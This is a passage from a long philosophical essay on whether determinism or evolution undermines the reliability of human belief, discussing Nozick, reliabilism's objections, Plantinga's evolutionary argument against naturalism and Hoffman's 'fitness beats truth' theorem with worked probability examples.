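Nozick's third condition may seem impossible to satisfy in a deterministic world. If the past and the laws of nature made a woman believe that there is a dog in her garden, it is hard to see how she could have failed to believe it.

She believes there is a dog because light bounces off it and enters her eyes, and her retinas send signals that put her brain in the state that goes with that belief. If there had been no dog there and the laws of nature were the same, the past would have to have been a little different. Perhaps the dog would have turned left at the gate that morning instead of right. Light would then have reached her eyes from the lawn behind where the dog actually stood, and the same laws would have put her brain in a different state, so she would not have believed there was a dog.

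Given the actual past and the laws of nature, she had to believe that there was a dog, but if there had been no dog, she would not have believed it. These claims are compatible because the first holds the actual past fixed, while the second concerns a case in which the past was different. It is a mistake to infer from the first claim that she would have believed there was a dog whatever had happened.

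Suppose a woman believes she sees a dog in the garden. Determinism does not guarantee that her belief depends on the dog. If a hypnotist had made her seem to see a dog there every day at noon, her belief would be just as determined, but it would not vary with whether a dog was there. We need to know what produced her belief to tell which kind it is.

Philosophers have since refined Nozick's condition 3, which they call sensitivity, and proposed an alternative called safety. Beddor states both as requirements on a belief that someone has formed by a particular method:

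- **Sensitivity:** in the most similar situations in which p is false and the person uses the same method to decide whether p, he or she does not believe p.
- **Safety:** in the most similar situations in which the person believes p by the same method, p is true.

A belief can be safe without being sensitive. For example, if you were floating in a tank and psychologists were successfully deceiving you, you would still believe that you weren't in one, so your belief that you are not in a tank is not sensitive. But if a life in a tank is a remote possibility, the belief is safe, because it is true in all situations much like the actual one. Some philosophers argue that determinism makes beliefs unsafe, which would be a problem even for beliefs that pass Nozick's sensitivity test.

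Nozick's conditions and the safety condition apply to one belief in one set of circumstances, and only a true belief can meet them. In Goldman's theory, justification depends on a process's track record over many uses, so a justified belief can be false.

### Three brains looking for predators

Determinism has little to do with accuracy, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an animal with a deterministic brain faces 100 scenes, 20 of which contain a predator. It reports a predator in 19 of those 20 scenes and gives a false alarm in 4 of the other 80. Of its 23 reports, 19 are true, or about 83 per cent.

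If the brain works as before, except that its verdict flips at random in one scene out of ten, it will on average report a predator in 17.2 of the 20 scenes that contain one (nine-tenths of the 19 it used to catch, plus a tenth of the one it missed). It will also give an average of 11.2 false alarms, because some of its correct verdicts that there was no predator will flip. Only about 61 per cent of its predator reports will then be true.

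A brain wired to report a predator every time is right in 20 scenes out of 100.

| Brain | Reports when there is a predator | Reports when there is none | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic detector | 19 of 20 (95%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 83% |
| Detector with random reversals | 17.2 of 20 (86%) | 11.2 of 80 (14%) | 61% |
| Always reports a predator | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20% |

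The best and worst of these three brains are both deterministic. The three differ in how much their reports depend on whether a predator is there. The deterministic detector is 90 percentage points more likely to report a predator when there is one than when there is not, and random reversals reduce this gap to 72 points. The gap is zero for the brain that always reports a predator. Randomly reversing a tenth of that brain's verdicts would not improve it either. It would report a predator in 18 of the 20 dangerous scenes and 72 of the 80 safe ones, so 20 per cent of those reports would still be true.

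The example also shows a weakness in measuring reliability by the proportion of true beliefs. A brain that never reports a predator is right in 80 scenes out of 100, though it ignores everything in front of it. Tang discusses a similar problem with a weather forecaster in Bali, where it rains on 70 per cent of days. The forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky. Her figures match the long-run frequency but are not much use. A determinist who wants to show that people have knowledge should therefore point to beliefs that respond to the facts, not just to a high proportion of true beliefs.

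Accuracy also depends on the surroundings, even when the brain and the laws of nature stay the same. In a place with only 20 predators in 1,000 scenes, the deterministic detector will still catch 19 of them, but it will also give 49 false alarms, so only 28 per cent of its reports will be true. An animal that moved there from a place with more predators might have no way of noticing the difference, which is why externalists say that a believer need not be able to detect reliability.

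### Accurate predictions and the nature of reality

An accurate detector might know that there is a predator, or it might only have a useful way of predicting what will happen next. Commenters in one online discussion of determinism disagreed about which is true. One argued that if our observations and the structure of our brains produce beliefs that match the world, we have all the knowledge we need, with or without free will. Another answered that we can check whether our beliefs predict our experiences, but not whether they correspond to reality. Different things might cause the same experiences, and a small improvement in prediction sometimes comes with a completely different picture of what exists.

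The history of science partly supports the second commenter. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel correctly predicted how much light glass reflects, using a theory in which light is a vibration in a medium called the ether, which does not exist. Fresnel's defenders can say that he was right about how light behaves and wrong about what it is made of, which is roughly what the first commenter meant by saying that successful theories share a structure with the things they describe.

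As an objection to determinism, though, this fails. The critic claims that if our beliefs are products of determined brains, they do not count as knowledge. But the ordinary scientific account of those brains includes the light, eyes and nerves that link beliefs to surroundings. Someone who doubts that whole account has a reason to doubt our knowledge of the physical world, but that reason does not come from determinism.

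The gap between prediction and reality matters more for the belief in determinism itself. Quantum mechanics has one version in which chance plays a part in every measurement and another, the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, that is deterministic. Both make the same predictions about the experiments physicists have carried out. So people who believe in determinism would probably go on believing it if it were false, which means their belief is not sensitive. The opposite belief is not sensitive either, since a libertarian who feels free would presumably feel just as free in a deterministic world. Whether the determinist or the libertarian is right, knowledge that a predator is nearby therefore fits Nozick's theory much better than knowledge of whether determinism is true.

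### Which process?

Reliabilists need to say which process produced a belief, and the difficulty of doing so is called the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it against them in 1998 with the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The process might be perception, vision, vision in good light, vision on a Tuesday, or recognising a maple from a particular distance. All these descriptions are correct, but the processes they describe may differ in reliability.

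A critic of determinism can make any belief look unreliable by describing its cause broadly enough. C. S. Lewis put a scientist's theory in the same class as the thoughts of a man with a bit of bone pressing on his brain, since the system of nature produced both. "Produced by nature" covers both careful measurement and raving, so we can learn almost nothing about either from its overall record. Describing a process too narrowly causes the opposite problem. If the description includes every detail of the person's brain and surroundings, then in a deterministic world the process will always be right or always be wrong, and every lucky guess will count as the product of a perfectly reliable process.

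Several answers look for a level between these extremes. Jack Lyons proposes that psychology should determine the level. On his view, the process is the set of steps by which the mind handles information, together with conditions that regularly affect those steps, such as lighting. The day of the week is excluded because it doesn't affect how Smith sees. Others rely on how people ordinarily describe thinking. In a study reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The answers tended to use the same verbs. People also tended to call a character's belief justified when they thought the character had formed it in a reliable way.

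These methods don't always agree. Most people would call it "seeing" whether Smith looked at noon or at dusk, while Lyons would probably count two processes with different success rates. Goldman suggested that reliabilists don't need a unique answer. If Geraldine sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique, a friend can see that she has a reliable way of shooting without being able to describe it in detail. That seems right for clear cases, but it helps little when two reasonable descriptions of a process give very different success rates.

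Rival theories also face a version of the problem. Juan Comesaña points out that anyone who thinks a justified belief must be *based on* good evidence has to explain what basing is, and then decide how to describe the link between the evidence and the belief.

### The clairvoyant

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman whose clairvoyant hunches are always right, but who has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One day Norman gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. According to the simplest kind of reliabilism, his belief is justified.

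BonJour thinks this is plainly wrong. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he believes it for no reason. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the thought as an "unfounded hunch". Lockie, who takes justification to mean reasoning as one ought, also requires more than reliability.

Keith Lehrer's later example is even closer to Sam's situation in DeVille's laboratory. A surgeon secretly implants a device in a patient called Truetemp. The device measures the air temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it, so he comes to believe that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and never checks. Unlike Sam's machine, which had no connection with the truth, Truetemp's device works perfectly. If his belief still seems unjustified, the reason must be something other than a missing connection to the facts.

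Goldman answered that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that he often believed things he couldn't explain, and that they usually turned out to be true. He hasn't, so he should conclude that he isn't clairvoyant. Beddor supports this with the case of Baby Norman, who is lying in a crib and believes, through clairvoyance, that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to learn that clairvoyance is unlikely or to look for signs of it. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, or at least much closer to being justified than the adult's.

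Lyons prefers to add a requirement about where an ability comes from. He thinks that a belief someone has not inferred is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight did, which rules out an implanted device. Beddor objects by imagining a species that has evolved clairvoyance. One member is born without it but gains an even better version after exposure to radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to Beddor no less justified than those of her relatives.

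Goldman's answer looks stronger to me than Lyons's, but it requires reliabilists to explain what a defeater is without mentioning evidence or good reasons. Goldman suggested that a belief is defeated if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led them to give it up. Suppose Dina sees a red sculpture and a museum employee tells her that it is really white and lit by red lamps. She could have relied on this testimony, which comes from a generally reliable person, and would then have stopped believing that the sculpture was red. So Goldman's account correctly implies that her belief is defeated. But if the curator then explains that the employee was thinking of a different exhibit, Dina should go back to trusting her eyes. Relying on the employee is still a reliable process that she could use, so the account wrongly implies that her belief remains defeated.

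The determinist's position differs considerably from Norman's. A woman who thinks that causes determine all her beliefs can remember thousands of occasions when she thought she saw a step and then stepped on it, whereas Norman has nothing like this to support his hunch. A critic may object that she is relying on her memory and senses to support those same faculties. That is a separate objection, and it applies to far more people than determinists.

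### The victim of a demon

Norman's case suggests that reliability is not enough for justification, and another example suggests that it is not necessary either. In this example, a demon causes all the perceptual experiences of a woman called Renée, whose life seems ordinary to her. The coffee cup she seems to pick up each morning does not exist, and her perceptual beliefs are nearly always false. Yet it seems reasonable for her to believe that there is a cup in front of her, because she has exactly the experiences that a person with a real cup would have.

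Nobody thinks that Renée *knows* there is a cup, because there isn't one. Her case therefore counts against the claim that justification requires a reliable process, but not against the same claim about knowledge. If she is justified, a lack of reliability would not automatically make a determinist's beliefs unjustified.

Some reliabilists say that Renée is blameless, but not justified, in believing that she has a cup. The comparison is with a driver whose speedometer has just failed and shows 59 miles an hour when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone. He has broken the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor isn't fully convinced by the comparison, because it is hard to say what Renée ought to believe instead. It would be odd to advise her to believe that she has no cup, or even to suspend judgment.

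Others judge Renée's way of forming beliefs by how it performs in normal conditions. One proposal is that conditions are normal for eyesight when it can perform its function, which is to represent nearby objects accurately. If Renée came from a world like ours before the demon caught her, her eyesight has this function, and her beliefs are justified even though the demon now prevents it from working. But if she and all her ancestors have always lived under the demon, their eyesight has never represented anything accurately, and it is unclear whether hers has this function. Whether her beliefs are justified would then depend on her family history, which seems strange because that history makes no difference to her experience.

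### Where reliabilism stands

Beddor calls reliabilism one of the leading theories of justification, but recommends only "cautious optimism" about it. He favours combining it with its main rival, evidentialism. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if and only if the person's total evidence supports it. They can say that Renée has the same evidence as someone with a real cup, and that Norman has no evidence about the president. They have more trouble explaining what it is to have evidence and what it is for evidence to support a belief. Beddor suggests that reliability could help. For instance, a person's evidence might consist of the mental states about which they can reliably form beliefs.

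A determinist can accept reliabilism, evidentialism or a mixture of the two. If evidentialists are right, justification depends on whether a person has evidence that supports the belief. A woman who sees paw prints in the snow has evidence that an animal has walked past, whether or not causes determined her to look down. A determinist would have trouble with a view on which justification requires freedom as well as accuracy and evidence.

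### Can our faculties vouch for themselves?

All these replies use science and everyday experience to show that determined minds can be accurate, but both come from the minds whose accuracy is in question.

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows the problem with using a source's own outputs to establish that it is reliable. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, and the gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no prior reason to think so. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so a simple reliabilist theory implies that her conclusion is justified, even though she has never checked the gauge against anything but its own readings.

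The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this difficulty isn't peculiar to reliabilism. It arises for any theory that lets people gain justification from a source before they have grounds for thinking the source reliable. Under a theory that rules this out, people would have to establish that their eyesight is reliable before trusting it, which would require another source whose reliability they would also have to establish. James Van Cleve argues that such strict theories lead to widespread scepticism.

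One suggestion is that Roxanne goes wrong because she would have scored any reading as correct, so her investigation could never have counted against the gauge. Dipping a stick in the tank could count against it, because the stick might come out dry when the gauge reads "full". People's checks on their own faculties are often more like the dipstick. If a stick looks bent where it enters the water, you can run your hand along it and find that it is straight. You have then used touch and memory to correct your sight, and you could easily have found that it was bent. Such checks cannot rule out an error that affects all our faculties at once, but they can find many smaller ones.

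Beddor also replies to the objection that we cannot tell whether our senses are reliable. You believe that they are, perhaps because you remember that they have seldom misled you. If the process behind *that* belief is reliable, the belief is justified, and in this sense you can tell. This will not persuade a sceptic who denies that justified belief is possible, but it does show how it is possible if the world is roughly as we think it is. The claim that *nobody* could know anything in a deterministic world is similarly sweeping, and a determinist can answer it by describing a deterministic world in which people do have knowledge.

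Even with libertarian free will, we would have to rely on our own reasoning to check our reasoning. Suppose a man finds it obvious that if rain makes the street wet, a wet street proves that it has rained. He is free, in the libertarian's sense, to accept or reject this inference. If he suspected a mistake, this freedom would help him, because he could hold back and look for it. But his suspicion would have to come from his own sense of what follows from what. If that sense is faulty, he may freely examine and accept the argument and still be wrong. Descartes tried to escape this circle by proving that God exists and would not deceive us, but he had to trust his reasoning to construct the proof.

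So the libertarian must also start by trusting faculties that nobody can test from outside, and can no more prove that they work than the determinist can. The circularity would be worse for the determinist only if determinism gave some reason to expect our faculties to fail. Determinism alone doesn't explain how brains came to be built as they are, though a particular account of their origin might bear on whether they are reliable.

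## Whether evolution gives us reason to trust our brains

Most naturalists think that natural selection built human brains, and many find this reassuring. The American philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in 1969 that creatures whose expectations always go wrong tend to die before they reproduce. An early human who took tigers for harmless pets would probably have left fewer children than one who took them for predators. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, spell out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

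1. Animals must interact with their surroundings to survive and reproduce, and their beliefs guide how they do so.
2. On the whole, true beliefs are better guides to action than false ones.
3. Beliefs have a basis in the brain.
4. So natural selection weeds out brain structures that give rise to false beliefs.
5. Natural selection is the main driving force of evolution.
6. So evolution will produce animals whose beliefs are mostly true.

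Step 2 has exceptions. The earlier detector was a careful animal that detects 19 of 20 predators and gives 4 false alarms in 80 harmless scenes. Suppose a needless flight does one unit of harm and missing a predator does 100. The careful animal's mistakes then do 104 units of harm. A jumpy animal that detects all 20 predators but also flees from 40 of the 80 harmless scenes suffers only 40 units. Selection will favour the jumpy animal, although it is right in only 60 of the 100 scenes, compared with 95 for the careful one.

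This "better safe than sorry" problem, which the philosopher Stephen Stich raised in 1990, is less serious than it looks. The jumpy animal can run without believing that there is a predator, just as people who leave a building when the fire alarm sounds often think it is a drill. And an animal that noticed all 20 predators with only 4 false alarms would do better than either, so selection still favours telling predators from shadows where the body can support the ability. Boudry and Vlerick accept that evolution sometimes sacrifices accuracy for speed, and that abilities that worked well in ancestral surroundings can mislead us in new ones. But they agree with Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who wrote that survival is natural selection's only hard currency but "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

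### Darwin's doubt

Charles Darwin was less confident about some human beliefs. In his letter *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, he rejected Graham's claim in *The Creed of Science* that natural laws imply a purpose, but said the book had expressed his own "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. He added that he always had a "horrid doubt" about whether human convictions are trustworthy, since the human mind developed from the minds of lower animals. He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, if it has any.

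Philosophers often quote this as a doubt about all human thinking. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, concluded from Darwin's letters and autobiographical writings that Darwin doubted only abstruse beliefs about metaphysics and theology, and beliefs based on intuition instead of evidence. In 1860, for example, Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the question of God was too profound for human beings, and that a dog "might as well speculate on the mind of Newton". He never suggested that evolution should make him doubt the evidence for evolution.

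In *From William Graham*, Graham replied that he could not see the force of the doubt. Our power of reasoning also developed from animals' powers, he wrote, and surely nobody distrusts it for that reason, so why should we distrust our intuitions? Darwin could have answered that survival tests some abilities much more than others. An ape that reasons badly about where the fruit is goes hungry, but a wrong opinion about the purpose of the universe doesn't affect whether it eats. This answer supports the narrow doubt without giving us reason to distrust everyday reasoning. It also applies to opinions about determinism, which don't affect whether an ape eats either.

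### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a Christian, developed a much more general doubt into an argument against naturalism. He first published it in 1991, devoted a chapter of *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) to it, and revised it several times, most fully in *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011). He argues against combining evolution with naturalism, by which he means the view that there is no God or anything like God, but he does not object to evolution itself.

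Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, a chapter from 2010, uses R for the claim that our faculties are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. N stands for naturalism and E for the claim that we evolved as current theory describes. P(R | N&E) is the probability of R given N and E. The argument runs:

1. P(R | N&E) is either low or inscrutable, meaning that we cannot tell what it is.
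2. So anyone who accepts N and E, and sees this, has a defeater for R, which is a reason to stop believing it.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for everything else the person believes, including N and E.
4. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept both N and E.

In support of step 1, Plantinga points out that selection acts on what animals do, and that it can act on their beliefs only through what the beliefs lead them to do. He asks us to imagine creatures much like us on another planet, and lists four possible relations between their beliefs and their behaviour:

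- **P₁:** Beliefs do not cause behaviour.
- **P₂:** Beliefs cause behaviour, but not because of their content (what they are beliefs about). Similarly, someone might read a poem so loudly that a glass breaks, but the meaning of the words has nothing to do with it.
- **P₃:** Beliefs cause behaviour because of their content, but the creatures would be better off without them.
- **P₄:** Beliefs cause behaviour because of their content, and this helps the creatures survive.

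Exactly one of these must hold, so the probability of R is an average over the four, in which each counts in proportion to how likely it is:

P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&P₁) × P(P₁ | N&E) + P(R | N&E&P₂) × P(P₂ | N&E) + P(R | N&E&P₃) × P(P₃ | N&E) + P(R | N&E&P₄) × P(P₄ | N&E)

Under P₁ and P₂, the truth of a belief makes no difference to behaviour, so Plantinga thinks selection gives us no reason to expect true beliefs. He sets P₃ aside as very unlikely. Even under P₄, the common-sense view, he sees a difficulty, because actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul whose false beliefs save him from a tiger. Paul thinks the tiger is a big friendly cat and wants to pet it, but he believes that the best way to pet it is to run away.

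Plantinga admits it is harder to see how *most* of Paul's beliefs could be false and still useful. He suggests they might all share one mistake. If Paul thinks every plant and animal is a witch, his belief "that witch is dangerous" is false but will keep him away from tigers. Even so, Plantinga is willing to put the probability of R under P₄ at 0.9.

With P₃ set aside, either content affects behaviour (C) or it doesn't. Plantinga calls an exact calculation laughable, but offers rough figures. He puts the probability of C at 0.3, because he finds it hard to see how the content of a brain state could affect anyone's muscles. He gives R a probability of 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the overall probability of R is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. The first three rows of the table give estimates he considers, and the last shows what follows for someone fairly confident of the common-sense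 view.

| Probability of C | Probability of R if C is true | Probability of R if C is false | Resulting probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

With Plantinga's other figures, the result falls below one half only if the probability of C is below about 0.43. Neels (2021) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* that most readers probably start out confident that the content of their beliefs affects their behaviour, so step 1 looks false to them. If Plantinga replied that we have no reason to favour any of the possibilities and should treat them as equally likely, the answer would depend on how we count them. Two equal possibilities, C and not-C, give 0.55. In 1993 Plantinga listed five possibilities, only one of which was the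 common-sense view. If each gets 0.2, and R has a probability of 0.9 on the common-sense view and 0.2 on the others, the answer is 0.34.

### Why a low probability is supposed to matter

Plantinga defends step 2 with a story about a thermometer. You buy one and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of his instruments unreliable, though you don't know how many. If your thermometer reads 30 degrees and you have no other information, you should not believe it. Plantinga thinks naturalists should take the same attitude to their own minds. Having their faculties tested in a laboratory would not help, because they would be relying on those faculties to believe that the laboratory exists and to read its report.

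This circularity affects everyone, not just naturalists, and Plantinga allows people to trust their faculties without proof until they have a reason to doubt them. He claims that naturalists who accept evolution have such a reason.

The factory's owner is known to sabotage thermometers, which is a definite reason for suspicion. Another of Plantinga's examples has no saboteur. A space traveller on a distant planet finds a radio-like device that produces English sentences about matters she can't check, such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She has no idea who made it or why, so she shouldn't believe what she hears. But she never had a right to trust the device, whereas by Plantinga's own account people start out with a right to trust their minds. It is less clear that they lose that right by failing to estimate a probability. Step 2 is much more plausible if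 the probability is low, so a lot depends on whether Plantinga can show that it is.

### A thousand beliefs

Reductive materialism is the view that having a certain content just *is* having certain neural properties. On this view, a belief's content does affect behaviour. But Plantinga says that those neural properties would have the same effects whether the belief was true or false. He infers that if we know only that a belief is useful, we should give it a probability of about one half of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, he calculates that the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

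The calculation is correct. It is equivalent to finding the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 750 times in 1,000 tosses. The average number of heads is 500, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically stray from the average) of about 16. So 750 is nearly sixteen standard deviations above the average, and adding up the exact probabilities gives about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

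But it assumes that beliefs are independent, and they are not independent in this way. Someone with good eyesight gets thousands of things right for the same reason. Suppose all 1,000 beliefs come from one faculty, which has an even chance of being good or bad. If it is good, each belief has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it is bad, each has a 10 per cent chance. Before we know which it is, any single belief still has a probability of one half of being true (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). But the probability that at least 750 are true is also about one half, because a good faculty is practically certain to reach that number and a bad one is practically certain to fall short.

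If the creature has ten separate faculties, each with 100 beliefs and an even chance of being good or bad, the answer falls between these two. To have at least 750 true beliefs, it will usually need at least nine good faculties, and its chance of reaching 750 is just under 2 per cent. That is low, but still more than 10⁵⁶ times as high as Plantinga's figure.

Dropping independence does not refute Plantinga's argument, though. We could not put much trust in a thermometer that had an even chance of being broken. Likewise, step 1 would still hold if he were right that a useful belief is as likely to be false as true.

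### Fitelson and Sober's criticisms

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object to this move from behaviour to truth. Plantinga had quoted Patricia Churchland's remark that evolution improves an animal's control of its body and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". Fitelson and Sober compare this to a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, because barometers fall when storms approach, but it adds no further evidence once you know that a storm is approaching. Similarly, once we know how a set of beliefs makes an animal behave, learning that the beliefs are true may not help us predict whether they will spread. True beliefs may still be likelier to spread than false ones, because they may be likelier to produce useful behaviour.

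Fitelson and Sober also object that Plantinga treats every belief he can imagine as if evolution could have produced it. Selection can only act on variants that exist. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running works better. To show that evolution was as likely to give us useful false beliefs as useful true ones, Plantinga would need some reason to think that our ancestors included people like Paul.

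Paul's beliefs also have to fit the rest of his life. If he thinks running away is the best way to pet *any* animal, he will never pet his dog. If he thinks this only about tigers, he will need other lucky mistakes to avoid snakes, cliffs and fires. Someone who knows that tigers bite, and doesn't want to be bitten, can use the same desire and the same way of thinking in all these cases. Christopher Stephens, whose work Neels reports, identified a range of conditions in which selection favours rules that lead to accurate beliefs and desires, even though a strange mixture of false beliefs and bad desires could produce almost any single action.

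On step 2, Fitelson and Sober point out that a person may have more to go on than evolution and naturalism. If you draw the seven of diamonds, you don't conclude that the pack was rigged just because an ordinary pack gave that card only one chance in 52. Similarly, we can't estimate the probability that special relativity is true given that birds fly, but this isn't a reason to doubt special relativity. Naturalists may have other reasons to think their faculties are reliable, or may not need any reasons.

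Plantinga says that all these other reasons come from the faculties in question. He has also objected that if naturalists could save R by adding it to their basic beliefs, anyone could get rid of any defeater that way. He is right about real defeaters. Sam cannot recover his trust in his answers by deciding to treat their accuracy as basic, because he has learned that DeVille's machine takes no account of the truth. But naturalists have not learned anything like that about evolution, though Plantinga tried to show in step 1 that they have.

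Step 3 is also too quick. Even if naturalists must give up the belief that at least 90 per cent of their beliefs are true, they might still believe that at least half are, and be confident about the ones they have checked. Fitelson and Sober suggest rating the reliability of our faculties subject by subject, which Plantinga accepts. We might then be very reliable about nearby objects and much less reliable about theology and theoretical science. Fitelson and Sober conclude that people who believe in evolution should be humble about their theories, including evolution, but need not give them up. They add that theists cannot answer total doubt either.

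In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded that a preliminary argument in his 1993 book contained an error, but said the main argument was unaffected. Omar Mirza defended him in a doctoral dissertation, *Naturalism and Darwin's Doubt* (2003), which finds fault with all the main objections published up to then.

### Where the content of a belief comes from

Much of Plantinga's case depends on how brain states get their content. He argues that a neural structure with the same neural properties but different content would have had the same effect on behaviour. Some critics of Davidson similarly thought that a belief's meaning might have no more effect on behaviour than the colour of pears has on a scale.

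Not all naturalists have to answer this, since a growing number reject materialism, as a critic writing for Internet Infidels notes. Materialists can answer, as in the debate over Davidson, that the content could not have been different unless something physical was different too. Boudry and Vlerick add an example. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the key now marked "4" still enters a three. It is the three key because of its connection to the rest of the machine. Similarly, nobody can attach just any content to a brain state, because its content depends partly on how it works with other states to guide behaviour.

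Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, argues that this connection is enough even if content causes nothing. Suppose a certain state, combined with a strong desire for water, usually makes people walk five miles south. That state is then much more likely to be the belief that water is five miles south than the belief that it is five miles north. People in this state will find water if the belief is true and go thirsty if it is false. So by favouring brains that lead people to water, selection would also favour brains that produce true beliefs about where water is.

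Plantinga replies to this in his discussion of reductive materialism. He grants that a belief's content just is a set of neural properties, but still says that its truth makes no difference to its usefulness, because those properties produce the same behaviour whether the belief is true or false. Boudry and Vlerick answer that he has confused what a belief makes someone do with whether doing it is a good idea. A woman who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it even if she is wrong, but the meal will do her good only if she is right.

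This seems right, and it undermines the figure of one half. Plantinga assumes that the belief is useful and then asks how likely it is to be true. If she believed that the mushroom was safe, and acting on that belief did her good, then the belief was probably true. Plantinga could avoid this conclusion only if a state that makes people eat mushrooms might just as well be a belief about something else. He has written that the beliefs accompanying our neural states "could be anything", but Law and the calculator example give us reason to deny this.

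Several philosophers have tried to explain in naturalistic terms what gives a brain state its content. Fred Dretske connected it with what the state indicates about the world, and Ruth Millikan with the job the state evolved to do. Plantinga thinks Dretske's attempt fails, partly because it cannot distinguish two beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. He also criticised Millikan in 2011, but according to *Millikan's Reply to Plantinga* (exapologist, 2012), she answered that he had badly misread her theory. No theory of this kind has won general acceptance, but Law's reply doesn't need a complete one as long as the behaviour a belief leads to helps determine what the belief is about.

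Plantinga also argues that many organisms survive without beliefs. Bacteria do very well, and an animal can flee predators using detectors that involve no belief. Boudry and Vlerick answer that most animals also survive without wings, but it does not follow that a swallow could. Once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions, false ones become dangerous.

Paul's belief in witches supports Plantinga's argument better than his behaviour with the tiger does, because the belief could survive all these tests. If Paul thinks the fig tree by the river is a witch with ripe figs, he will still find the figs. His belief is strictly false, but it correctly represents where the tree is and what is on it. Evolution could easily have left us with mistakes like this about the underlying nature of things, while making us accurate about the features that affect our survival.

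Boudry and Vlerick think science can correct many such mistakes. Generations of people developed the theory of evolution by comparing fossils, using microscopes and criticising each other's work, rather than just trusting the intuitions that selection had given them. The theory contradicts a common intuition that species never change. People whose reasoning gets only some things right can still improve it in this way, provided they can notice when a prediction fails.

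### "Fitness beats truth"

The psychologist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution has misled us much more deeply. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps you open a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman thinks our perceptions of space and objects similarly guide our behaviour without resembling anything in reality.

One of his examples, which Shermer (2015) retells, is a beetle whose males mate with anything large, brown, shiny and dimpled. This worked until people began throwing away beer bottles that fitted the description, and the males tried to mate with those until they died. But the example is also evidence against him, because the beetle's rule worked only as long as it reliably picked out females.

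Hoffman's main evidence comes from mathematical models. Hoffman and Singh (2012) explain that the benefit of an action depends on the animal, its condition and the type of action, as well as on the world, and they report that in evolutionary games perception tuned to fitness routinely defeats perception tuned to truth. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues prove a general theorem to this effect. It assumes that perception works by inferring the state of the world from sensory signals, and it compares two ways of using those signals. *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* describes them using an animal that is choosing a territory:

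- The **truth strategy** works out which state of the world is most probable given each signal, treats that state as certain, and picks the territory where it would bring the highest payoff.
- The **fitness strategy** picks the territory with the highest expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all the possible states, with each counted according to its probability.

Suppose the signal from territory A means a 40 per cent chance of ideal conditions, with a payoff of 10, and a 30 per cent chance each of drought and flood, both with a payoff of 0. The signal from territory B means a 60 per cent chance of slightly dry conditions, with a payoff of 6, and a 40 per cent chance of slightly wet ones, with a payoff of 5. An animal using the truth strategy takes A to be ideal and B to be slightly dry, so it chooses A and gets 4 on average. An animal using the fitness strategy compares the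 average payoffs, 4 for A and 5.6 for B, and chooses B.

The theorem is correct, but "truth" is a strange name for the truth strategy. An animal that uses it ignores evidence that A is more likely than not to be a disaster. A person who took truth seriously would believe that A is probably not ideal and would choose B. Hoffman can reply that an animal with the fitness strategy need not represent any of these probabilities, since evolution might simply make B look more attractive. That is possible, but the animal would then correctly represent B as the better choice. So the theorem shows that animals do badly if they treat a single best guess as certain, not that accurate information is useless to them.

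A related paper from the same group, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, makes no assumptions about how perception works. It considers every way payoffs could depend on the state of the world and argues that hardly any preserve the world's structure, such as the order of quantities from small to large. With ten levels of water and ten possible payoffs, for example, there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign a payoff to each level. Only 92,378 of these, about one in 108,000, have payoffs that never fall as the water rises. An animal that perceived only payoffs would therefore almost certainly be unable to tell the order of the water levels.

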